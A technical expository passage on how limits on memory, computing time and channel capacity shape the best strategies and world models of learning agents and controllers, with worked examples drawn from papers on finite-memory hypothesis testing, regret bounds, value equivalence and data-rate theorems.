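When an observation can take more than two values, the near-optimal machine changes state only on the value that most strongly favours each hypothesis. Suppose the tosses arrive three at a time and the machine has two states. If it stores which side came up more often in the last group, it is wrong 35.2% of the time. If it changes its answer only after three heads or three tails, it is wrong 22.9% of the time, even though it ignores 72% of the groups. A group with two heads and one tail is evidence for the 60% coin, and an ideal observer would use it, but the two-state machine could do so only by overwriting an answer that probably rests on stronger evidence.

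Berg and colleagues compare this approach with a scaled-down version of the ideal that counts the heads in a block of k tosses. This machine has to track both the count and its position in the block, which requires on the order of k² states, so its error falls at best exponentially in the square root of the number of states. With machines that wait for rare, decisive events, the error falls exponentially in the number of states itself.

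Another problem shows how abruptly a memory limit can change the best strategy. A learner has to find a hidden string of d bits. Each observation gives a random set of positions and whether the hidden bits there add up to an odd or an even number. With about d² bits of memory, the learner can store roughly d observations as equations and solve them together. With a little over d bits, it can discard nearly everything and wait for equations that involve a single position, which reveal that bit directly. For 20 hidden bits, the equation for any particular bit turns up about once in a million observations. Ran Raz proved that any learner with fewer than d²/25 bits of memory needs at least 2^(d/25) observations, so there is no efficient compromise between the two strategies.

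### Why randomness can replace memory

A random strategy is an average over fixed strategies, and at least one of those must do as well as the average, so an observer without limits never needs randomness. According to Berg and colleagues, this argument fails under a memory limit because the better fixed strategy may behave differently at different times. For example, it might leave an end state on the 137th tail but not on the 138th. To follow it, the machine would need a clock, which takes up memory. If the machine can use an outside clock that takes up none of its memory, three states are enough to make the error as small as we like.

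For the two coins, randomness saves little memory. In the table, a plain counter with four states matches the limit for three states with randomness, and one with six states matches the limit for four. A machine without randomness therefore never needs more than one extra bit. Hellman proved that for any given problem the number of extra bits needed is at most a fixed number, however large the memory. But that number varies between problems and has no upper limit. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) shows that for any number of states there are problems in which every deterministic machine of that size does barely better than guessing, while a randomised machine with two states is almost never wrong.

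A deterministic machine can draw on the tosses for randomness, for example by leaving an end state only after a long run of tails, but it then needs extra states to detect the run. *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (2020) points out that storing random bits taken from the data can substantially increase the memory needed.

The effect of randomness also depends on the task. Berg and colleagues report that when a machine has to estimate a coin's chance of heads, randomizing the machine doesn't change how fast its squared error falls as states are added.

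### A controller that cannot see a switch

Randomness can be even more valuable to a controller with no memory. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example with two hidden states, one observation and two actions. It works like a switch that the controller can't see. At each step the controller pushes the switch up or down, earning 1 if the switch moves and losing 1 if it was already in that position.

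A controller that could see the switch would always push it the other way and earn 1 at every step. A deterministic controller without sight or memory must make the same push every time, so at best it earns 1 once and then loses 1 at every later step. If the controller instead pushes up with probability x and down otherwise, the switch moves in a share 2x(1 − x) of steps. This share is highest at x = 1/2, where the switch moves half the time and the controller breaks even on average.

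If each payoff counts for 10% less than the one before it, the controller that can see has a total of 10, the best deterministic controller without memory has −8, and the random one averages 0. One bit of memory is enough to alternate between the two pushes, which gives at least 8 from any starting position. Singh and colleagues can make each of these gaps as large as they like by increasing the size of the payoffs.

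The ideal policy here is "push down if the switch is up, and up if it is down". If we merge the two positions, we have to pick one push for both, and either choice gives the worst result in the comparison. The best policy without memory chooses between the pushes at random, with probabilities that appear nowhere in the ideal policy.

Singh and colleagues built this example to show how bad things can get, so we can't infer from it how often real tasks are like this. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, policies without memory do fairly well in many partially observed tasks, although finding the best one is NP-hard. In another of Singh and colleagues' examples, no single policy is best from every starting point, because making one action more likely improves the prospects from one observation and worsens them from another.

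### When less computing time calls for more structure

When computing time is limited, the best solution can be larger than the ideal one, whereas simplifying the ideal one would make it smaller. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure that captures this. Like research on bounded optimality, the measure compares whole programs that a limited machine could run.

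Let X be a dataset and T a time limit. The candidates are all programs P that can, within T steps, assign a probability to any possible dataset and generate samples with those probabilities. Each program's score is its length in bits, |P|, plus the average surprise of the data under its probabilities, E[log₂(1/P(X))]. The program with the lowest score is P\*. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, which measures how much structure an observer with that much time should learn. Its average surprise is the time-bounded entropy. A program that is 1,000 bits longer therefore scores better only if it reduces the average surprise of the whole dataset by more than 1,000 bits.

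A time limit can hide structure from an observer. A secure pseudorandom generator might stretch a secret 128-bit key into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every key, so the output has only 128 bits of uncertainty for that observer, but a time-limited observer can't tell the output from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that such output has nearly maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time.

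But a time limit can also create a need for structure. The main examples from Finzi and colleagues are cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so 8 bits specify a rule. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to take a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later, using 100 million tokens of data for each rule. The models quickly mastered rule 15, whose patterns repeat and whose data had little epiplexity or entropy. They made no progress on rule 30, whose data had maximum entropy and no epiplexity. They kept improving slowly on rule 54, whose data had high epiplexity even though the program that generates it is no longer than those for the other two rules.

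The method for predicting rule 54 with the shortest description is to apply the rule 48 times. A model without enough time for that has to use shortcuts, such as recognising patterns that travel along the row and learning what happens when they collide. Describing these patterns and their collisions takes more bits than describing the rule.

In a further experiment on rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predict the final row directly with models that write out the intermediate rows. The direct models did better with little computing power, and their epiplexity at first rose as computing power increased. Beyond a threshold, the step-by-step models suddenly had the better total score and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, because the added computing power had made a simpler solution feasible.

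This is good evidence that the best program found can get shorter as the time limit loosens. It is weaker evidence about what the models had learned, since a score does not show which patterns a model uses, and Finzi and colleagues say only that the step-by-step models "likely" simulated the rule. They could also search only among networks they had trained, so their figures may be some way from the true optimum. They consider the drop unusual and expect that, with natural data, more computing power will normally reveal more structure.

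Another experiment in the same paper shows that predicting data can require more than generating it. A program generates sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, using a random table of the chances that each symbol follows another. The model sees the table with the entries for some symbols missing and must estimate those chances from the sequence so far, which the program never does. If the table is complete, the model only has to read it, and if every entry is missing, it only has to estimate. Epiplexity was higher between these extremes, where the model must do both.

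### When merging is still optimal

We therefore can't infer that a limited machine should be deterministic, use all the evidence, have a shorter description or treat two pasts alike just because the ideal one does. Each of these inferences can fail when the limit affects how the machine updates its memory, chooses its actions or computes its answers.

When the limit affects only storage, the best limited machine can still be a simplified ideal one, as it is for the lossy predictive states under a bit limit. Suppose a memory can take a fixed number of values, the learner sees the whole past before choosing one, and a later decision depends on the past only through that value. Each value leads to a certain way of acting, so the learner should give each past the value with the highest expected payoff. The best value depends only on the belief state, so pasts with the same belief can share a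 value without lowering the expected payoff, and choosing values at random brings no benefit.

If a machine updates its memory at every step, each possible observation must also move all the ideal states in a merged group to the same group. The two-state learner for the a/b source meets this condition, because another a lengthens every run of a's and a b ends every run. The group "more heads than tails" does not meet it, because a tail moves some of its states out of the group and leaves others in it. Meeting the condition shows only that a deterministic machine can carry out the merger. The odd-even machine for the a/b source also meets it, but predicts poorly. Whether a merger is worth making depends on how much the learner loses by treating the merged states as the same.

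## Which situations a limited memory can afford to confuse

A learner that treats two situations as the same has to act the same way in both, and regret measures how much worse it does as a result. Unlike the good regulator theorem, the theorems showing that low regret implies a world model also cover agents that aren't optimal. Their contrapositives describe how much performance an agent loses when it can't remember everything.

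### What an agent's choices reveal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that sees the full state of its environment and pursues goals made of up to n steps in sequence. The paper assumes that the agent's chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Some goals force the agent to commit to one of two incompatible outcomes, such as an action having a certain result at most k times in 100 attempts, or more than k times. A competent agent changes its choice as k passes the number of times the result is likely to occur, so its choices reveal the probability of the result. The paper turns this into an algorithm that estimates every transition probability, meaning the chance that an action in one state leads to another state. If the true probability is P, the error is at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 −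 δ))). An agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action reveals nothing useful about these probabilities, even if it is optimal.

Now suppose the agent has too few parameters to hold the model. The algorithm is the same for all agents and takes only the policy as input, so, apart from a fixed overhead, a policy that fits into N bits can't yield a model that needs more than N bits. If every sufficiently accurate model is longer than that, the agent must fall below the assumed success rate on at least one goal. Recovering one transition probability takes only about n goals, so the agent can do well on the goals that test the transitions it has learned and badly on others.

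The error formula also indicates which transitions an agent can leave out of its model. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for a transition with probability 0.5, and at most 0.015 for one with probability 0.01. A model that treats the second transition as impossible is off by 0.01, which is within the bound. Richens and colleagues conclude that weaker agents need only sparse models of the more common transitions. "Common" here means likely once the agent has taken the action. How often the agent would normally visit the state doesn't matter, because the goals test every state and action directly.

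These transition probabilities are fixed properties of the environment, which a network would store in its parameters. The agent sees the full state, so it needs no memory of the past to know where it is. An agent that sees only part of the state does need that memory, and if the memory is small, the agent has to use the same memory state for some different pasts.

### The cost of merging two pasts

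Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a lower bound on the regret that such sharing causes. In the proof, the agent bets on tests, each consisting of a sequence of actions and an event to look for afterwards, such as turning left twice and seeing a door. The agent bets on whether the event will occur before the actions are taken, and it succeeds if the bet was right.

Let p be the probability of the event, given everything the agent has observed so far. The margin m of the bet is the distance between p and 1/2. The better bet wins with probability 1/2 + m and the worse one with probability 1/2 − m. Nayebi expresses regret as a share of the best achievable success, so an agent that makes the worse bet has a regret of 2m/(1/2 + m), which equals 4m/(1 + 2m). If the margin is at least γ, the regret of a wrong bet is at least

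c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

At a margin of 0.1, the better bet wins 60% of the time and the worse one 40%, so c = 0.4/1.2 = 1/3. At a margin of 0.3, the bets win 80% and 20% of the time, and c = 1.2/1.6 = 3/4.

Suppose two pasts share a memory state but call for opposite bets on some test, each with a margin of at least γ. The agent has to bet "yes" with the same probability q after both. If "yes" is right after the first past and wrong after the second, the agent makes the worse bet with probability 1 − q after the first and q after the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so the agent makes the worse bet half the time, averaged over the two pasts. Its average regret is therefore at least c/2, even if the agent randomises its bet.

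Nayebi's Theorem 5 extends this from one pair to many. An evaluator draws pairs of pasts that end in the same observation, so that only memory can tell them apart, and draws a test for each pair. The merging is harmful if the two pasts share a memory state and the test calls for opposite bets with margins of at least γ. Then

average regret ≥ (probability of harmful merging) · c/2.

If an agent's average regret is 1%, the probability of harmful merging is at most 2.7% at a margin of 0.3 and at most 6% at a margin of 0.1. The theorem doesn't require the agent to be optimal, so it still applies when the memory is too small for the ideal structure. The bound permits some harmful merging, and more of it where the bets are close to 50/50.

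### Three situations and two memory states

An invented example, not from Nayebi's paper, shows which situations a small memory should merge. A learner meets three situations and has to bet on the answer to one of two equally frequent questions. It has two memory states and must choose a state before it sees the question.

| Situation | Chance of "yes" on question 1 | Chance of "yes" on question 2 |
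|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose first that the situations are equally common. If B and C share a state, the learner bets "no" on question 1 and loses nothing. On question 2 it has to bet the wrong way in either B or C, which lowers its chance of success there from 0.6 to 0.4. That situation comes up a third of the time and the question half the time, so the average loss is 0.2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.033. If A and B share a state instead, question 2 causes no loss, because either bet is equally good in A. But on question 1 the learner has to bet the wrong way in either A or B, which lowers its chance of success there from 0.9 to 0.1. The average loss is then 0.8 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.133, four times the loss from merging B and C.

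Now suppose that A occurs only 2% of the time, and B and C 49% each. A learner that merges A with B will bet as B requires, and loses 0.8 × 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.008. One that merges B with C loses 0.2 × 0.49 × 1/2 = 0.049. The memory with the smallest loss now merges A with B, even though they call for opposite bets on question 1, the clearest distinction in the example. With equal stakes, giving A a separate state is better only if A occurs more than one time in nine.

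Higher stakes can reverse the result again. If a success in A is worth ten times as much as one elsewhere, merging A with B loses 0.08, and merging B with C is the better choice. The result reverses when a success in A is worth just over six times as much as one elsewhere.

| Merger | Equally common | A occurs 2% of the time | A occurs 2% of the time, with ten times the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
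| B with C | 0.033 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| A with B | 0.133 | 0.008 | 0.080 |
| A with C | 0.133 | 0.008 | 0.080 |

Which situations a limited memory should merge depends on their frequency, margin and stakes. When two merged situations call for opposite bets on a question, the loss from a wrong bet in either one is its frequency times its stakes times 2m, where m is the margin. The learner should accept the smaller of these two losses. It should choose the merger with the lowest total loss across all questions, weighting each question by how often it comes up.

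Merging two situations can add little loss under one set of frequencies and much more under another. If the learner has merged A with B because A was rare, and A later becomes as common as the others, its loss rises from 0.008 to 0.133. The learner can't use its memory to adjust, because it has no record of which of the two situations it is in.

Nayebi's bound covers only part of this calculation. It doesn't include stakes, and it gives the two members of a merged pair equal weight, although a learner that merges a rare situation with a common one will favour the common one. Measuring regret as a share of the best success also narrows the differences. A wrong bet on question 1 reduces success by 0.8, four times the 0.2 reduction from a wrong bet on question 2 in B or C, but the normalised regrets are 8/9 and 1/3, a ratio of less than three. The theorem shows that harmful merging causes regret,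 but it doesn't rank the mergers available to a particular learner.

According to another of Nayebi's results, agents whose regret approaches zero on the same tests end up with matching memories, provided they draw no unnecessary distinctions and the tests expose every relevant difference. A capacity limit can remove this agreement. When A is rare, merging it with B does exactly as much harm as merging it with C, so two learners could both reach the constrained optimum, one by merging A with B and the other by merging A with C.

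### How the questions shape the memory

Bets with only two answers leave many differences between situations untested. If an event has a probability of 0.9 after one past and 0.6 after another, the best bet is "yes" after both, so merging the two pasts doesn't make the bets worse. Nayebi proves that some differences never affect the best bet. For example, a hidden coin might have landed heads with probability 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another, with every future observation repeating the result. The best bet on any test is then the same in both environments, so even a perfect betting record doesn't reveal which probability is right.

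Nayebi addresses this by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Like the ticket prices in Wentworth's betting task, the extra choices mean that merging situations hurts the agent's performance in more cases. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, an observer can also recover the agent's implied probabilities with a mean squared error of at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05 if there is no regret and at most 0.15 if the average regret is 1%.

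An agent can have a good average score and still be totally confused about a rare kind of question. Nayebi derives a bound for each group of tests by dividing the general bound by the group's share of all tests. With an average regret of 1% and a margin of 0.3, as before, the probability of harmful merging is at most 5.3% in a group that makes up half the tests, but the bound sets no limit for a group that makes up 2% of them. Even if every test in the smaller group exposed a harmful merger at exactly this margin, the agent's regret would rise by only 0.75 percentage points.

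Outside the betting setting, *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), a preprint on memory for language-model agents, gives an exact condition for merging pasts. A group of pasts can share a memory state with a loss of at most ε if and only if some single action comes within ε of the best one after every past in the group. How similar the pasts look doesn't matter. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the preprint reports that a memory system built on this principle recovered 83% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, compared with 66% for retrieval based on descriptions.

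The condition makes good groups hard to find. A past after which an event has a probability of 0.5 can share a state with one at 0.9 or with one at 0.1, but the last two can't share one with each other. Even when every pair of pasts in a group can share a state, the whole group may not be able to. Suppose there are three actions, and each of three pasts rules out a different one. Any two of the pasts have a usable action in common, but the three together have none. The preprint proves that deciding whether a given number of memory states can keep the loss below a given level is NP-complete. So even a designer who knows every payoff may not have enough computing time to find the best grouping.

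This preprint differs from the three-situation example in two ways. First, its agent sees the question before it selects a memory state. If the learner in the example could do that, two states would be enough for A, B and C, since it could separate A from the others for question 1 and C from the others for question 2. It must instead write its memory before the question arrives, so it has to give up one of these distinctions. Second, the preprint's main measure is the worst loss after any past, so it doesn't matter how often each situation occurs. By that measure, merging B with C is always best, even if A occurs once in a million. Ordinary training minimises an average loss, which favours giving up A when it is that rare.

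### Hidden domains that need different actions

An agent may also have to remember which kind of world it is in. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that act in several domains with different dynamics and get no label for the current one. They suppose that two domains share a bottleneck, a state that every sufficiently good policy reaches with probability at least ρ within T steps. The good actions there are different in the two domains, and in each domain they are worth at least g more than all other actions. Let d be the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. If an agent is close enough to optimal for the bottleneck condition to apply, and its shortfall in every domain is below

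½ · ρ · dᵀ · g,

then the distribution of its memory states at the bottleneck must differ between the two domains.

The threshold depends on both how often the agent reaches the bottleneck and how much is at stake there. Suppose the value gap is 0.5 and d is 0.99. If the agent is guaranteed to reach the bottleneck within ten steps at least 90% of the time, it must distinguish the domains to come within 0.20 of optimal. If the guarantee is only 1% of the time, the theorem requires this only of agents within about 0.002 of optimal. If some action is good in both domains, the theorem doesn't require the agent to distinguish them, however much they differ in other ways.

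Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with a small gridworld called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and one going down, and the agent is told which end to reach. The "up" and "down" actions work as expected in the normal domain and are swapped in the other. A fixed rule without memory makes the same choice at the fork every time, so for each goal it can succeed in at most one of the two domains, or half the cases.

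After training, a network without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, averaged over eight runs. Networks with some memory of the episode succeeded 75% to 88% of the time, and a network without memory but given the domain as an input always succeeded. Lack of memory limited the first network to 50%, but training left it far below that constrained optimum. Yamin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to conflicting training signals, which made the network hesitate at the fork or turn back. The memory networks' remaining errors may also come more from training than from missing information, since a recurrent network given the domain label succeeded only 78% of the time.

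The researchers then used a simple linear classifier to try to read the domain from each network's activations at the fork. On the first visit, its accuracy was at chance for every network tested. If a network entered an arm and came back, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100% for the networks with memory and stayed at 50% for the one without. Chance accuracy on the first visit is expected, because moving along the corridor gives no clue about the vertical controls. For the same reason, no unlabelled agent could meet the theorem's premise on that visit, since the theorem compares it with an agent that is optimal for the domain from the start. The experiment therefore illustrates the argument better than it tests the theorem.

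Telling two domains apart requires much less than modelling them, because a single bit can distinguish normal controls from swapped ones. Yamin and colleagues prove that an observer can reconstruct the local dynamics from memory if the memory is also good enough to predict the values of a range of extra goals, each testing what happens one step ahead. Success at the main task doesn't guarantee this added assumption. In ForkWorld, a decoder using one recurrent network's memory predicted the wrong next state at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common next state. A decoder using the activations of the network without memory did no better than guessing.

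### What a bounded controller stores and what it could exploit

The results so far start from an agent's performance, whereas Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, starts from the agent's capacity and asks which distinctions could matter to any agent of that size. In the classic Myhill–Nerode theorem, which is about machines that read strings of symbols, the smallest machine merges two beginnings of a string when no continuation distinguishes them. In the preprint, Nixon replaces the continuations with controllers that have a limited number of internal states and act for a limited number of steps.

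Two pasts of equal length belong to the same class if every controller in a fixed family would face the same probabilities for all future observations after either one. Merging each class into one state gives a simplified environment, called the quotient. Nixon proves that, among simplifications built from classes of pasts, the quotient is the unique smallest one that preserves what every controller in the family would observe. This requirement is stricter than value equivalence, under which a model must preserve only the values that matter for choosing actions. Controllers in the main theorem's family can use a clock that doesn't count towards their memory. For them, the quotient preserves the expected result for any objective that depends only on observations and actions, but this isn't guaranteed for rewards that depend on hidden states.

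The quotient depends on the agent's capacity, but it does not describe the agent's memory. Nixon's figures for a standard problem called Tiger show this. An agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. It can listen for the tiger, which loses 1 point and gives an unreliable clue, or open a door, which gains 10 points or loses 100. Nixon calculated the quotient for controllers with a single internal state and a clock. Over ten steps there are 2,047 possible pasts, and the quotient still has 1,024 classes.

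A controller with one internal state can't store which of these 1,024 classes it is in, so it follows a fixed schedule of actions regardless of what it observes. Under the usual rewards, the best schedule is to listen at every step, which gives a total reward of −10.

The classes remain separate because the quotient compares what would happen next, not what the controller remembers. After several sounds from the left, another sound from the left is more likely, even for a controller that always listens and retains nothing. Someone who knew the past could use this difference to choose a better schedule for the remaining steps, but the controller can't, because it hasn't stored the past. Without the clock, controllers can only repeat one action forever, and the quotient shrinks to 56 classes. The size of the quotient therefore depends on how controllers can act, even when neither kind can store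 anything about its observations.

The quotient is better understood as a list of differences that an agent of a certain kind might be able to exploit with outside help. For the objectives the theorem covers, an agent can safely merge pasts that belong to the same class. The theorem doesn't imply that a limited agent does or should keep different classes separate. The exact quotient distinguishes pasts regardless of how often they occur or how much is at stake.

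Nixon also considers a looser version, which merges pasts if they lead to sufficiently similar futures. On a 3 × 3 grid, this reduced 85 pasts to four classes, and the best controller in the simplified problem was also the best in the original. But this was an easy test, because there were only five controllers to choose from. The looser version still doesn't weight pasts by how often they occur. Neither version examines what any particular agent's memory contains, whereas Yamin and colleagues did this by training a classifier on the activations at the fork.

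## What a limited controller or planner must model

The agent in ForkWorld has to remember one fact that stays true for the whole episode. A controller of a physical system has to track a state that changes at every step, often through a sensor link that carries only a few bits at a time. For linear systems, control theorists know exactly how many bits the controller needs.

Suppose a system's state consists of three numbers, called modes, which a controller tries to keep near zero. Without control, the first mode doubles at each step, the second grows by a factor of 1.5, and the third halves. At each step, a sensor measures the modes and sends the controller a message, and the controller can then raise or lower each mode by any amount.

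Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, proved the data-rate theorem in papers from 2004. To stabilise a linear system, the channel to the controller must carry more bits per step than the sum of log₂ of the growth factors of the unstable modes, those that grow when left alone. Here the sum is log₂ 2 + log₂ 1.5 = 1 + 0.585 = 1.585 bits, and the third mode adds nothing because it is not unstable.

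Suppose the controller knows only that the first mode lies in an interval of length 1. One step later, the interval has length 2. Pushing the mode moves the interval but doesn't shorten it, so only a message can bring the length back to 1. One bit ("upper half" or "lower half") is enough. For the first two modes together, the uncertainty is a rectangle whose area triples at every step, so offsetting the growth takes an average of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits per step. The channel can spread its bits over several steps. For example, eight bits every five steps, or 1.6 per step, distinguish 256 cases, while the area grows by a factor of 3⁵ = 243.

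The third mode's uncertainty halves without any message. That doesn't reduce the bits the other two need, because a box that gets thinner in one direction can still grow without limit in the others. An ideal controller would track all three modes, but one with 1.6 bits per step can ignore the third and still stabilise the system. The theorem's bit count covers only information about the current state. The theorem assumes the sensor and controller already have the growth factors, and it sets no limit on their memory or computing time.

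### When stability is not enough

A stable system can still wander far from zero. Suppose a random disturbance with a variance of 1 hits each mode at every step, and a mode's error is its average squared distance from zero. Even a controller with perfect information can't cancel a disturbance before it arrives, so the lowest possible error is 1 per mode.

Let a be a mode's growth factor and b its cost. After each message, the controller's estimate of the mode still has some error, with variance D. By the next step, growth has turned this into a²D and a new disturbance has added 1, so b = a²D + 1. The next message must reduce the variance from b back to D, which takes ½ log₂(b/D) bits. Substituting for D gives a minimum rate of

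log₂ a + ½ log₂(b/(b − 1)).

Tatikonda and Mitter derived this formula with Anant Sahai, for disturbances that follow a bell curve. The first term is the one in the data-rate theorem. The second is the additional data rate that precision requires, and it rises without limit as the cost approaches 1. Practical codes need a slightly higher rate than the formula gives.

| Cost of each unstable mode | Bits for the mode that doubles | Bits for the mode that grows by 1.5 | Bits for the mode that halves | Total |
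|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.08 | 0.66 | 0 | 1.74 |
| 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 0 | 3.58 |
| 1.1 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 0.73 | 5.77 |
| 1.01 | 4.33 | 3.91 | 2.33 | 10.57 |

The third mode has a cost of 1.33 without any control. How much an extra fraction of a bit lowers a mode's cost depends only on that cost, so the controller should give its bits to the modes with the highest cost. The third mode should get none until the other two have come down to 1.33, which takes 3.58 bits per step. After that, all three modes should share additional bits equally. A controller that minimizes cost therefore has to track the third mode only if it has more than 3.58 bits per step, and one that needs only stability never has to track it.

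### Models that give the same values

The controller in this example was given the dynamics. A planner usually has to learn them, and it may have too few parameters for a correct model. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) proposes a standard for judging the models such a planner can represent.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Its model gives, for each state and action, the expected reward and the probability of each next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function v assigns a number to every state, such as the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Planning methods improve these numbers by Bellman updates. For a policy π, the update replaces the value of a state s with

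average of [reward + γ · v(next state)],

where the average runs over the actions that π takes in s and the states they lead to, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Starting from zero everywhere, one update gives the expected reward over one step and a second update extends it to two. Repeated updates converge to the policy's true long-run value.

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if every Bellman update with those policies and functions gives the same result in both models. A planner that uses its model only for these updates will behave the same with either one.

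Grimm and colleagues illustrate this with three states, which we can call Home, East and West. A robot earns 1 point on every step that ends at Home. From East or West it always goes straight back. At Home it can wait or roam, with these results:

| Model | Home, East, West after waiting | Home, East, West after roaming | Action the model favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | Wait |
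| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | Roam |
| Nearest to value equivalence | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | Wait |

East and West have the same value for this robot, since both lead Home in one step. A model in which waiting leads West 40% of the time and never East therefore gives exactly the right values, even though its transition probabilities are wrong.

In the lower two rows, the model also has limited capacity. For each action, it has one adjustable number, the probability of East, and must split the remaining probability equally between Home and West. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model, makes the observed moves as probable as possible. The fitted model gets the probability of East right, so the equal split puts the chance of staying at Home after waiting at only 0.3. The robot then prefers to roam and earns 0.625 points per step instead of 0.714.

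No model of this form is exactly value equivalent, because the probability of Home can't exceed 0.5. The closest one sets it to 0.5 and leads to the right action. But it assigns zero probability to a move that happens 40% of the time, so its average surprise as a predictor is infinite.

### How more tasks pin down the model

The probabilities of Home, East and West after waiting sum to 1, so a model has two free numbers for that action. If its updates must be correct for the value function that gives 1 to Home and 0 elsewhere, the probability of Home must be 0.6, but the remaining 0.4 can be divided between East and West in any way. Requiring correct updates for more value functions determines that split only if at least one of them values East and West differently, and then only the true model remains.

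Grimm and colleagues prove the general version. Enlarging the set of policies or value functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and a new function has no effect if it is a weighted sum of earlier ones. When the sets include every policy and every function, only the true model is left. One policy per action is enough to cover all the policies, so which models remain then depends on the value functions. In a world with 68 states and four actions, the transition probabilities contain 4 × 68 × 67 = 18,224 free numbers. Each independent value function imposes an equation for every state and action, 272 in all, so 67 suitable functions determine the whole model. Wentworth's memory theorem depends on a variety of ticket prices in much the same way.

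If the planner can't hold the true model, adding tasks eventually leaves no equivalent model within its limit. Suppose the robot now earns its points for arriving at East. Waiting is again the better action, earning 0.286 points per step against 0.125 for roaming. The maximum-likelihood model gets this right, but the model that worked for the first task makes the robot roam, because it puts the chance of reaching East by waiting at zero. No setting of the model's two numbers works for both tasks, because the first requires East to be less likely after waiting than after roaming, and the second requires it to be more likely.

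A limit on the planner's value functions, by contrast, reduces what the model has to get right. Suppose the planner sorts the 68 states into ten groups and always gives the states in a group the same value. It then needs only the probability of moving to each group, so the number of free quantities falls from 18,224 to 4 × 68 × 9 = 2,448. The model can be wrong in any way about which state within a group comes next.

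### The first tests with limited models

Grimm and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 on tiny problems. In Four Rooms, the agent crosses a grid of 68 cells to reach a corner, and one move in ten goes astray. In Catch, which has 250 states, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. For each problem, they collected a million transitions from an agent that acted at random. They fitted one model by maximum likelihood and another by value equivalence, planned with each, and measured how well the resulting policies did in the real environment. They reported results over 30 runs.

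The model's capacity is limited by making every transition pass through one of a fixed number of intermediate points. The current state determines the probability of reaching each point, and that point then determines the probabilities of the next state, regardless of the previous state. With ten intermediate points, the Four Rooms model would have 1,360 entries for each action instead of 4,624.

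The value-equivalent models led to better policies than the maximum-likelihood models in all these comparisons, and the advantage was particularly clear under the tighter limits. But in one set of experiments, Grimm and colleagues fitted the value-equivalent models using the true value functions of randomly generated policies, which gave them information that an agent learning from scratch wouldn't have. A second set is more convincing because it used only functions that the agent could represent. The value-equivalent models still led to better policies there, including on Cart-pole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where both the model and the value functions were neural networks.

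### The simplest model within a tolerated loss

Exact value equivalence can't help an agent choose a model if the agent is too small to represent any equivalent one. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) treats the choice among inexact models as a rate-distortion problem in which the agent must compress the environment.

The agent starts with a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. The rate is how much information a simplified environment carries about the true one. The distortion is the square of the largest gap between the two environments' Bellman updates, across all states and all the chosen policies and value functions. The agent aims for the simplified environment with the lowest rate, R(D), among those with an average distortion of at most D. When D = 0, the simplified environment must be exactly value equivalent to the true one, and a larger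 D lets the agent discard more information.

Posterior sampling, a standard method, draws one environment from the agent's current beliefs before each episode. The agent acts as if that environment were the true one and updates its beliefs afterwards. Arumugam and Van Roy add a step in which the agent replaces the sampled environment with a simplified version and acts optimally for the simplified version.

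Their motivating example is a world made of many separate problems that the agent faces at once, where the n-th problem gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. Posterior sampling tries to learn all of them. Arumugam and Van Roy suggest that an agent can learn the first few and neglect the rest, but how well this works depends on how fast the rewards fall. With a million problems, the first thousand can give up to 7.5 per step in total, and the other 999,000 up to 6.9. If the limits were 1/n² instead, the first ten problems would account for 94% of the maximum total reward. A simple model is therefore a good substitute only if the combined effect of the details it omits is small.

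The main result limits the agent's total regret over K episodes of H steps each, averaged over the environments it might be in:

regret ≤ √(Γ · K · R(D)) + 2KH√D.

The first term is the regret from learning the simplified environment. Γ is an upper limit on the ratio of squared regret in an episode to the information the agent gains from it, so it is low if mistakes are informative. The second term is the regret from aiming to learn the simplified environment instead of the true one, and it grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while the first grows only with the square root of that number.

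As an invented example, let H be 10 and Γ be 100, with a reward of at most 1 per step. Suppose an exact model takes 10,000 units of information and a simplified one with D = 0.0001 takes 100.

| Episodes | Bound on regret per episode, exact model | Bound on regret per episode, simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 3.36 |
| 1 million | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 100 million | 0.10 | 0.21 |

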